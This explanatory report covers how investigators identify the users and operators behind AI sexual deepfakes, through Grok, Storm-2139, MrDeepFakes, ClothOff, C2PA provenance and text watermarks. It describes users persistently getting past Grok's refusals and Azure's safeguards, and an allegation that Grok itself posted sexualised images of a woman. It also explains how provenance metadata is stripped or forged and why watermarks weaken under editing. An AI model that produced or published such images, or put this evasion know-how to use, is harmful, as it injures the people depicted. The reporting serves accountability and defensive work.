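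The complaint also contains the nearest thing to a success rate for provider reports. According to the complaint, as quoted by Brittain (2026) in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, or every 214 suspended accounts. The true rate could be higher, because several reports can concern one user and arrests take time. The number of reports is also doubtful, since Fernández had already put the 2026 total at over 127,000 in April. The resubmitted reports might explain the difference, but xAI has not said so publicly.

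### Whether the user or the provider should answer for the image

xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", in a passage quoted by Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). On this view, the responsible person is the one who chose the victim, uploaded her photo and typed the request. The company's terms forbid sexual images of real people, and Grok refused Harwood on "numerous occasions". Musk had taken the same line in January, in a post quoted by Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, when he wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

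On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that executives removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users, then misled the public about how well the remaining protections worked. The states are seeking an end to these practices, civil penalties, and the return of illegal profits. SpaceX did not immediately comment.

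Both suits rely on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images within days around the new year, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. If that is roughly right, most of those users cannot have been as persistent as Harwood allegedly was. The argument that Grok is a neutral tool is more convincing when a user spent weeks getting around refusals than when a single request produced the image. Even in Harwood's case, the argument is weakened by xAI's own account, which says he used his accounts from 8 December to 18 February. xAI did not shut him out during those ten weeks, despite Grok's repeated refusals.

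Grok may also publish the images that users ask it to make. A plaintiff in a California suit against xAI posted a photo of herself on X on 1 January. She claims that Grok itself created and publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Users requested the images, but if she is right, a company account published them.

Holding users responsible does not require excusing the provider. Unlike a victim who sues an anonymous user, one who sues the provider already knows whom to name, so she needs no unmasking order. She may instead have to fight to stay anonymous herself, as the women in Kim's report did against xAI in late July 2026. The ruling in their favour did not settle who was liable for the images.

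A victim who wants to identify the user has to rely on records held by a company that may be her opponent in another lawsuit. xAI has good reason to disclose a user's exact prompts when it blames him for the content, but it has a reason to delay if the same logs would show how easily Grok complied. Police can overcome that reluctance with a warrant, which a private plaintiff can't use.

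## Storm-2139, MrDeepFakes and ClothOff: finding the people who run the tools and sites

The people who run nudify apps and deepfake sites are often as anonymous as their users, unlike xAI, which a woman can sue by name over a Grok image. Since 2024, prosecutors, companies and journalists have worked hard to identify these operators, often before looking for individual users.

One reason to look for operators is that a single operator can serve a huge number of people. CFake, a site for fake nudes that US authorities took offline in June 2026, had about 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot, and French police arrested one suspected administrator. Operators also find it harder to disappear than creators, who can post a picture once and abandon the account. An operator has to keep paying for a domain name, a hosting company and usually a way to take payments. Each supplier has records,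 and a gaming company used a copyright subpoena to get GoDaddy's records of domain owners.

Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg says he wants to target "the infrastructure of crime" and that the people hosting the content are a good place to start (Lane, 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*). Targeting hosts makes sense if the aim is to reduce the supply of deepfakes, but it does not identify who made the pictures of a particular victim.

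An investigation can take a site offline, name an operator, bring an operator to court, or identify who made a particular picture. News reports tend not to distinguish between these results, although any of them can happen without the others.

### Microsoft sues ten unknown people

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using credentials stolen from its customers to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. They allegedly generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. CyberScoop reports that the company did not yet know the defendants' names and identified them only by the websites and tools they used.

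Because the credentials were stolen, the usual method of tracing an image through the account that generated it would have led to a paying customer who had nothing to do with the image.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) rests on the federal anti-hacking statute, the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, trademark law, the racketeering statute, and Virginia law on trespass and interference with contracts. The claims all concern harm to Microsoft and its customers, so the company did not need a celebrity to come forward. It probably also faced less resistance over anonymity than a defamation plaintiff would, because breaking into a computer service is not speech.

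The court allowed Microsoft to seize aitism.net, a website the company considered essential to the operation. According to teiss, Microsoft wanted the seizure to help identify the perpetrators as well as disrupt them. The order could take effect even if an operator in Iran ignored it, because Verisign, the company that manages all .net addresses, is based in Virginia and has to comply. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the unsealing of the case to 10 January 2025.

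### What the members did next

Microsoft was watching the group's online channels when the case became public. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members guessing which of them were the Does. One anonymous post claimed that a member called "Fiz" had leaked his own name on two coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some members also published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

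The lawyers then began to receive emails, including several from suspected members who blamed other members. One email, sent the day after the unsealing, had the subject line "drago", and its sender said that this was the man the lawyers wanted. Another sender claimed that one service in the network had more than 3,500 users.

These messages gave Microsoft leads that a hosting company could not have provided, but the senders had an obvious reason to blame somebody else. Microsoft says it identified people through "investigation and discovery" (discovery is gathering evidence under a court's authority). It has not published the evidence behind each name.

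On 27 February 2025, ten weeks after filing the suit, Microsoft named four people as developers of the tools:

- Arian Yadegarnia, who Microsoft believes is "Fiz" and lives in Iran
- Alan Krysiak, or "Drago", in the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, or "cg-dot", in Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, or "Asakuri", in Vietnam

These are a plaintiff's allegations, and no judgment in the case appears to be public. In the complaint, the plaintiff says only that each man "appears to reside" in the place named.

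Microsoft also said it had identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again. It believed another operator lived in Austria, but gave only an alias.

The amended complaint names people accused of supplying the tools, but the suit was much less successful at identifying creators. Seven users of the tools remained Doe defendants. Four had allegedly made sexual images of celebrities, and the complaint identifies them only by their aliases. The other three appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, but did not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

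Microsoft had named the wrong people in an earlier suit of this kind. In 2011 it sued a businessman and his company, dotFree Group, over Kelihos, a network of hijacked computers. It was the first time Microsoft had named a defendant in such a case, according to *Microsoft Drops Suit Against Firm In Botnet Case*, a post by wiredmikey on the technology site Slashdot. About a month later, after the man volunteered evidence, Microsoft concluded that neither he nor his company had controlled the web addresses in question. It announced a settlement and dropped its claims against them.

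The mistake is easy to make because the owner of a domain can let other people run addresses under it, so domain records may lead to the owner while somebody else runs the site. The businessman could clear himself because he knew about the accusation and had evidence to offer. Someone whom Microsoft wrongly named would find it harder if they lived in a country without easy access to an American court.

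### The pharmacist and MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes made without consent, with about 12 million monthly users in late 2023. It closed on 4 May 2025, and its operators blamed the loss of an unnamed "critical service provider". Three days later, the investigative group Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Danish outlets Politiken and TjekDet identified David Do, a hospital pharmacist in Ontario, as a key administrator.

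The reporters could not issue subpoenas, so they used traces already online, going back years, to connect several online personas to Do. In this kind of work, called open-source investigation, the investigator looks for details that appear under both a false name and a real one.

The strength of such a match depends on how many other people share the details. Suppose an anonymous administrator has mentioned his profession, home city and car. To use invented figures, the profession fits one adult in 500, the city one in 20 and the car one in 200. If these details are independent, the combination fits one adult in two million, or about 15 people in a country of 30 million adults. An email address that appears on both an anonymous account and a named one is much stronger evidence, because usually only one person controls it. An investigator still has to rule out a shared or hijacked account,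 or a planted connection.

The site went down soon after the reporters asked Do for comment, which slightly strengthens the case that he had a say in running it. But a supplier's withdrawal would explain the closure equally well, and both may be true.

The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* summarises CBC as finding that Do ran the site. Bellingcat describes him as a key administrator, which leaves open whether others also ran it. The hospital organisation that employed Do placed him on leave, and he reportedly left soon afterwards. No criminal case against him seems to have followed, so no court has weighed the evidence.

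The investigation also did not publicly identify the people who made the videos. The Logic reports that the site paid video creators in cryptocurrency, which could help trace them. Many cryptocurrencies publicly record every payment, and if someone converted the coins into ordinary money at an exchange, police can ask the exchange for that person's name. Police would need the site's payment records or cryptocurrency addresses, and the exchange would need to have checked its customers' identities.

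### ClothOff: a known classmate and an unknown company

A New Jersey girl says she knows who used the nudify service ClothOff on her picture, but her lawyers have struggled to find the people who run it.

In October 2025, a 17-year-old girl sued ClothOff in federal court in New Jersey, represented by a Yale Law School professor, his students and a trial lawyer. When she was 14, a male classmate allegedly used ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. The picture then spread through group chats and social media. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, notes that earlier lawsuits had mostly targeted the people who created and shared such images. Suing the classmate would not have stopped others from using the service. According to the complaint, as reported by New Jersey 101.5, someone had already used ClothOff in 2023 to make sexual images of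 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17.

The main defendant is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands. The suit also names individuals as the app's developers. The messaging service Telegram is a nominal defendant, meaning the girl's lawyers included it mainly so that a court order would bind it. According to India Weekly, people could use ClothOff through bots, or automated accounts, on Telegram.

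The lawyers suing ClothOff knew the company's name, but TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* reports that just finding the defendants had been a challenge. John Langford, one of the plaintiff's lead lawyers, said they believed that a brother and sister in Belarus ran the service, perhaps as part of a larger network. No court has endorsed this theory. The two main app stores had removed ClothOff and most social platforms had banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram.

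No later ruling in the case appears to be public. If the defendants never appear, the girl could ask for a default judgment, as the New Hampshire voters did against Steve Kramer. A judge in New Jersey would have little power over someone in Belarus, but an order might still persuade or compel companies elsewhere to stop carrying the service.

The suit also asks the court to order ClothOff's owners to delete all the images. Deletion could destroy the only evidence another victim could use to identify a creator. The court could avoid this by having a neutral party preserve the account and payment records before the images are deleted.

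San Francisco has had more success against operators. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify sites, which together had drawn 200 million visits in six months. Ten later went offline or became inaccessible in California, though the sites that were only inaccessible in California may still have been open elsewhere.

One defendant, Briver LLC, ran sites that let users make sexual images of children as well as adults, according to San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu. ABC7 News reported in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* that Briver agreed to leave the business permanently and pay $100,000. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that Chiu had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers by February 2026.

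Prosecutors can sometimes reach operators abroad. A Ukrainian developer spent a year in jail for running OnlyFake, a site that used AI to make images of fake identity documents. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan considered that year sufficient punishment. Someone with a convincing fake document could also use a false name to pass the identity checks that some AI companies now run.

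### Fourteen domains in 2026

In June 2026 the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish certain sexual deepfakes without consent. A federal judge had found probable cause that people were using the domains to violate the law. The sites showed female politicians, journalists, athletes and entertainers, and visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". TechSpot reports that the sites depicted 14,000 people.

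The case began with a tip from Italian police. American investigators gathered evidence and sent it to France, where police opened their own investigation and arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June. French authorities also seized cryptocurrency. TechSpot reports that the suspect is 47 and is accused of being an administrator of CFake. The charges are French, and *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, mentions no American charges.

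The three countries exchanged evidence under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* lists the powers they used, including expedited preservation, which freezes records while the slower formal request for them proceeds. Freezing them can be crucial when companies delete sign-in logs after a few weeks or months. The same page credits the treaty with helping bring about "arrests across the United States, France, and Italy", but the only arrest it describes is the one in Nice.

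The Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized 12 more domains in September. The sites sold deepfake videos of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life. The investigation began when a victim complained about images of her on a site. *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) calls this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites. That may be true by number of sites, but if TechSpot's figure is right, CFake alone showed more than ten times as many people as these 12 sites combined.

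Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the Manhattan seizures. They said they were investigating individuals but did not name them, and Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that Bragg declined to say whether charges would follow. The seizures rely on a state law under which publishing an intimate image without consent can be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. Extraditing a foreign operator for such a minor offence would probably be hard. Bragg's office said it would watch for the sites returning under new names, which is a real risk if the operators remain free and still have the files.

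| Case | Site or service | Operator named | Operator in court | Creators publicly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | One website seized | Four people, by Microsoft | Sued; no known judgment | None by real name |
| MrDeepFakes | Closed | An administrator, by journalists | No known case | None |
| ClothOff | Still online when TechCrunch reported | A company and alleged developers | Sued; hard to find | A classmate, according to the plaintiff |
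| Briver's nudify sites | Shut down | The company | Settled for $100,000 | None |
| CFake and SOCFake | Two domains seized | Not in the US announcement | One arrest, on French charges | None |
| Manhattan sites | Twelve domains seized | None | Nobody charged at the announcement | None |

### Whether the seizures exposed uploaders

Neither the federal prosecutors nor Bragg's office appears to have said that the seized material identified uploaders. Seizing a domain gives the authorities control of a web address, so they can show visitors a police notice, but it does not by itself give them the server holding the videos, sign-in logs and user accounts. That server may be with a hosting company in another country. To get the data, police need to make a separate demand to that company or gain access to an administrator's devices.

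The Manhattan investigation may still extend to some users. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, describes the people under investigation as both using and running the sites. Anyone who sold videos there had to be paid somehow, and payment records could be more useful than usernames for identifying those sellers.

Prosecutors have also charged individuals. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes two men accused in 2026 of posting thousands of images and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew. Like the Louisiana boys, they were charged with publishing the material rather than creating it. Cole reports that the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. His devices held over 3,000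 abuse images, some real and others made with AI.

A seized user database may not show who made the pictures. CFake's 200,000 accounts, for example, may include creators, people who reposted their work and people who only looked. An upload log could separate posters from viewers, but it could not tell which posters had made the pictures.

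## Content Credentials: signed metadata and what platforms do with it

Some AI tools write a record into each file they generate, so an investigator who has the file can start from the tool. This is useful because taking a deepfake site offline seldom reveals who made its images, and upload logs identify only who posted them. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which calls them Content Credentials. They consist of provenance metadata with a cryptographic signature. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) traces the standard to a partnership that six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, formed in 2021. Camera makers also use the standard to sign ordinary photographs. Adoption is voluntary, but the EU's duty to mark AI content gives companies a new reason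 to use it.

### From assertions to a signature

The technical name for the signed record is a manifest. C2PA's explainer describes how software builds one and how other software checks it:

1. The tool writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when and how it came into being, what edits followed, and whether AI was involved.
2. The tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so the hash binds the manifest to that exact file.
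3. The tool lists the assertions and their hashes in a statement called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a named holder, usually the company that makes the tool.
4. If the new file includes material from older files, the tool records these as "ingredients" and copies in any manifests they have. A picture that someone generated in one program and cropped in another can therefore contain a record of both steps.
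5. To verify the file, a reader's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature, and checks whether the certificate holder is on a list of trusted signers.

If a creator edits the manifest to name a different AI tool, the altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If he also changes the claim, the signature fails, and he cannot make a new one in the company's name without its key. But he can delete the entire manifest, and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against this. The blog Low Entropy points out that nobody will notice the deletion, because most files have no such metadata.

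The record of earlier versions is weaker evidence than the record of the current version. The new file usually doesn't include the original picture, so a reader can't recalculate the original's hash. The editing program checks the older manifest once, when the user imports the picture, and the reader has to trust the result it recorded.

### What an investigator learns from a manifest

Suppose someone posts a fake photograph of Ruth Vale, the invented councillor, accepting an envelope of cash. It comes from an equally invented image generator called Paintbox, and the file still has its manifest. In plain words, the manifest might contain the following:

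| Part of the manifest | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Claim generator | Paintbox, version 3.1 | Identifies the tool |
| Action | Created with generative AI | Supports Vale's statement that the scene never happened |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 20:14:07 UTC | Narrows the search of the company's logs |
| Ingredient | One uploaded photo, with no manifest of its own | Suggests that the creator started from a real picture |
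| Hash | A string calculated from the image | Shows whether anyone has altered the file since |
| Signature | Certificate issued to Paintbox Inc. | Identifies the company to ask for records |
| User | No entry | None |

The Washington Post found the same kind of information in a real video from Sora, OpenAI's video app. The video's manifest listed the app, listed OpenAI as the issuer, and marked the clip as made with generative AI. The Post does not describe anything in the manifest that identified the account.

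C2PA left people's identities out of its core standard to protect their privacy. A manifest can still help investigators find the user if the provider has kept suitable logs. If Paintbox generates 10 million pictures a day, a timestamp accurate to the second would narrow the search to about 116 pictures. If the company stored each picture's hash with the account that requested it, one search would find the account. Investigators could then demand the subscriber records, as in the Grok and ChatGPT cases.

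### Adding a name, and who vouches for it

People who want their names on their work can add an identity assertion, an optional extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* describes two ways to add one. An organisation such as a news publisher can sign with its own certificate. An individual can go through an "identity claims aggregator", a company that collects evidence about the person and signs a statement for that file.

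The evidence can be a government identity document, control of a website, membership of an organisation, a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet. These differ greatly in strength. A passport check ties the file to a legal name, while a social media check shows only that somebody controlled an account, which may be pseudonymous. In the published example, an Adobe service verifies accounts on Instagram, Behance, LinkedIn and Twitter, and records when it verified each one.

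A reader also has to decide whether to trust the aggregator. Its valid signature proves only that whoever controls a particular identifier signed the statement, and anyone can create one type of identifier. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that software that trusted these self-created identifiers "would let an attacker assert any identity." The initiative's software therefore trusts only aggregators on an approved list. Investigators who skipped that check could accuse an innocent person whose name a forger had put in the file.

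Identity assertions will rarely expose the creator of a fake nude, because they are optional. They are more useful to photographers who want credit and newspapers that want readers to recognise their pictures. Details of a camera or a place can endanger a source even without a name. C2PA's explainer gives the hypothetical example of a human rights group that removes a witness's details from footage of police violence before passing it on. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) discusses whether compulsory marks could expose a filmmaker who leaks footage of corporate wrongdoing.

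### Recovering a manifest after somebody strips it

C2PA addresses deleted metadata by keeping a second copy of the manifest online and giving people a way to find it from the picture alone. It calls this link a soft binding, and there are two kinds.

A watermark can carry an identifier that a detector reads and uses to look up the stored manifest. With a fingerprint, someone who finds a copy can search the company's store for the closest matching fingerprint and retrieve the manifest filed with it.

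Watermarking or fingerprinting could have helped in the hypothetical case of the boy who posted a screenshot of a fake nude. A watermark might have survived the screenshot, and the screenshot would look enough like the original for a fingerprint search. But the app's operator would have had to set up either system beforehand, and the operator of a nudify app has little reason to do so. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers in October 2025 added neither the visible watermark nor the Content Credentials.

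A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one still in its file. The screenshot is a different file, so its hash doesn't match the one in the manifest, and the investigator cannot prove that the picture is unaltered. A fingerprint search can also return the wrong picture. If, hypothetically, a store held a billion fingerprints and the software wrongly matched one unrelated picture in every 100 million, each search would produce about ten false matches. Someone should therefore compare the pictures by eye before asking a company for a user's name.

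### One Sora video on eight platforms

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large social platforms using the default settings for a new post. They then checked whether each platform had kept the metadata and labeled the video.

None of the eight platforms kept the Content Credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything unusual about the clip, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that users had to click to open. Google (YouTube's owner), Meta and Microsoft (LinkedIn's owner) sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

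A test with one video can't measure how often each platform fails, but all eight platforms stripped the credentials, which suggests that stripping was normal. Someone who downloaded the clip from any of them could not have learned from its metadata that it came from Sora.

### Two audits of labels

Indicator ran a larger test in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no others.

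For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has explained many of the remaining failures by looking at which kinds of metadata each platform checks.

| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | What it missed, according to IPTC |
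|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content from Meta's tool |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from Google's tools |
| YouTube | About 50% | Images from Meta's tool, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Images from Meta's tool, among others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Content marked only with C2PA metadata |

OpenAI and Google use C2PA manifests but follow different versions of the standard, while Meta's tool puts a note in an older type of photo metadata that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn checks for C2PA manifests but not for IPTC's note, while Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest checks for both but cannot interpret Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn and Pinterest each handled content from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%.

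IPTC recommends that AI companies put both IPTC and C2PA metadata in every file. That should produce more labels, but the C2PA metadata is better evidence because its signature would reveal changes. Anyone with a metadata editor can add or change an ordinary IPTC note.

### Why the lost manifest matters more

Viewers need labels because few of them will inspect a file's metadata before believing a video. An investigator usually already knows that the file is suspect and wants to know which company to ask for records. An intact manifest helps with that even if the platform shows no label, but an "AI-generated" label alone does not.

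A platform can check a file's manifest when a user uploads it and add a label, but then publish a copy without the manifest. It can also check the manifest and show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

His remark suggests that when the public copy lacks a manifest, the platform may still have the original upload or a record of what the manifest contained. Neither the Post nor Indicator tested this, since they could see only what the platforms displayed. Police investigating a fake should therefore ask the platform for the original file, any provenance data it took from that file, and the poster's subscriber records, and should ask early, before the platform deletes them.

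A victim without police help relies more on the public copy. If a friend received the picture as an email attachment, that file is worth saving because it may still have the manifest, which a screenshot would lose.

### Valid signatures on false pictures

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certificate signed the claim and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the assertions in the claim are true. In 2025 Nikon suspended the certificates for the signing feature on its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the camera would put a valid signature on an image it had not taken. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* suggests that the feature was still unavailable in 2026.

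In another failure like Nikon's, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026) included an AI-generated image that passed C2PA verification as an unedited photo from a Google Pixel phone. Fstoppers adds that even a correctly signed photo can show a staged scene or have a misleading caption.

A genuine signature can also lead an investigator to the wrong company. Suppose someone crops an AI picture that has already lost its manifest, using an ordinary editing program, and saves it. The program may add a valid manifest that names only itself. An investigator who relied on this manifest would send a demand to a company that had no record of the picture's creation. C2PA acknowledges that provenance is not always complete.

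Even a manifest that names the right company does not identify the poster, so investigators would still have to trace the posting account.

### How much the standard promises

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, warns people not to expect too much security from these systems, according to *Digital Provenance*, an assessment of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake. C2PA's members partly agree. The group's explainer describes Content Credentials as "not a cure-all for misinformation" and leaves readers to judge whether signed information is true. Paquin (2025), who works on the standard, writes that it "is not a silver bullet" and argues for combining it with other methods.

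They disagree less about the technology than about how the public will interpret it. C2PA can carefully state the technology's limits in its documents, but most people will see only a badge or a label. The Washington Post writes that technology companies had promised "a tamperproof marker", and few readers of that description would expect the marker to disappear on upload.

Rubinlake also cites researchers who analysed C2PA's core protocols mathematically and found that the current specifications fail to meet their own security goals. The caveat that a signature does not guarantee truth does not answer this more serious criticism, because the researchers dispute whether the standard reliably protects the record itself. An investigator can still use a manifest as a lead, since the company named in it can check it against its logs, but treating the manifest alone as proof in court would be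 much riskier.

### Adoption since the tests

More companies now use the standard. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates supported it. Samsung's Galaxy S25 and Google's Pixel 10 phones can sign photos as they take them, according to Rubinlake. OpenAI's detector for Sora's invisible marks was for internal use only in October 2025, but the company's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* now links to a public verification tool.

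TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had by then labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that users add. The total does not show how many of those items arrived with a manifest, or whether people who download them can still read the manifest.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that files still often lose their credentials. Rubinlake cites a June test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. Obstacles at the other six included file transfer limits and older publishing systems that strip metadata.

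Starting in 2027, California will forbid large platforms to strip provenance data, according to the newsletter AI Frontiers. If they comply, a victim could download a fake from the platform and learn which company's tool made it, without persuading the police to seek the original upload. The rule can't help if the creator removed the manifest before posting the fake or used a tool that never added one.

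## SynthID and Claude's text watermark: marks that name the model

A screenshot removes a file's signed metadata, but a watermark is part of the words or pixels, so it usually remains in copies. Google marks the output of its AI tools with a family of watermarks called SynthID. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID's text method for Claude. An investigator who detects one of these marks learns which company's AI was involved, even if the file carries no other information.

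### How a choice of words can carry a mark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, and readers seldom care which does.

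A watermark changes the source of the randomness. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how SynthID-Text, the version Google built into its Gemini chatbot, picks each token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same seed.
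2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a hidden score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. To anyone without the key, these scores look random.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
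5. The winner becomes the next token, and the process starts again with a new seed.

Suppose a two-round tournament has four candidates, drawn in this order: "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". The hidden scores here are invented.

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

"Grey" beats the first "overcast", "windy" beats the second, and "windy" wins the final. A different preceding phrase would change the scores, and "overcast" might win. Across all possible seeds, either word in a pair is equally likely to win, so the tournament favours no word in the long run. Google compared user ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

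The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates the seed at each position, looks up the hidden scores of the token there, and averages them. In text a person writes without the key, about half the scores are 1. Marked text has a higher average because the watermarking process favors tokens that score 1.

### Why length matters so much

A simplified version with one round and two candidates shows how strong the evidence is. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it has a 75% chance of scoring 1. If the software draws the same word twice, the chance stays at 50%. If the candidates differ 40% of the time, the share of words that score 1 is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%, compared with 50% in unmarked text.

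A z-score measures how far a result is from what chance would give, in units of the usual random variation. For a text of n words in which 60% score 1, it is:

z = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (0.50 ÷ √n) = 0.2 × √n

At 200 words, z is about 2.8, a score that roughly one unmarked text in 400 would reach by chance. At 800 words, z is about 5.7, which only about one unmarked text in 100 million would reach. A 200-word result is useful to a detective who already suspects one letter, but a school that checked 10,000 unmarked essays of that length would wrongly flag about 25 of them.

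Factual writing leaves the model less choice of words. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If the two candidates differ 10% of the time, the share of words that score 1 falls to 52.5%, and 800 words give a z of only 1.4. Matching the evidence in 200 words of freer prose would take 3,200 words. Code also leaves less choice, because an arbitrary substitution could break the program.

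The watermark is even harder to detect when Claude only lightly edits a text. Suppose a woman writes an 800-word complaint and asks Claude to correct the grammar, and Claude changes 40 words. The other 760 are hers and score 1 about half the time. Even if 60% of the changed words score 1, the overall share is 50.5% and z is about 0.3, which is not unusual for unmarked text. Later changes to a marked text also weaken the evidence, since each new word alters the seeds for the words that follow it.

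The real SynthID-Text detector gets more evidence from each word than this example suggests, because Google's tests generally used 30 rounds, though each later round adds less. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that can leave texts with unclear scores undecided, which reduces errors.

Translation is riskier for innocent people than proofreading. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries a mark even if a person wrote the original. If a whistleblower writes a letter in Polish and uses Claude to translate it into English, readers could dismiss it as AI-generated. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that the mark shows that Claude worked on a text, but not that Claude wrote it from scratch.

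### What Claude's mark leaves out

Anthropic says its watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", and that neither the mark nor the key contains anything that would reveal the user. The key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of a text. A low score does not mean that a person wrote it, because another company's model would use a different key, and perhaps a different method, and Anthropic's detector would not find that mark.

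Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Police outside the EU, such as those in Louisiana, therefore benefit too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark also appears in text that people generate through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has added it to many models that it released before the rule took effect. On six of these older models, certain developer settings can make the mark unreliable.

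Anthropic said in August only that a detection service was coming, and the service is now in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and European civil society groups. Some business customers that must check their own output can also use it. A private person like Ruth Vale, the invented councillor, would probably have to ask the police or a newspaper to run the check. She could check a picture or other file herself with Anthropic's free public tool, which reads the signed metadata in files made with Claude.

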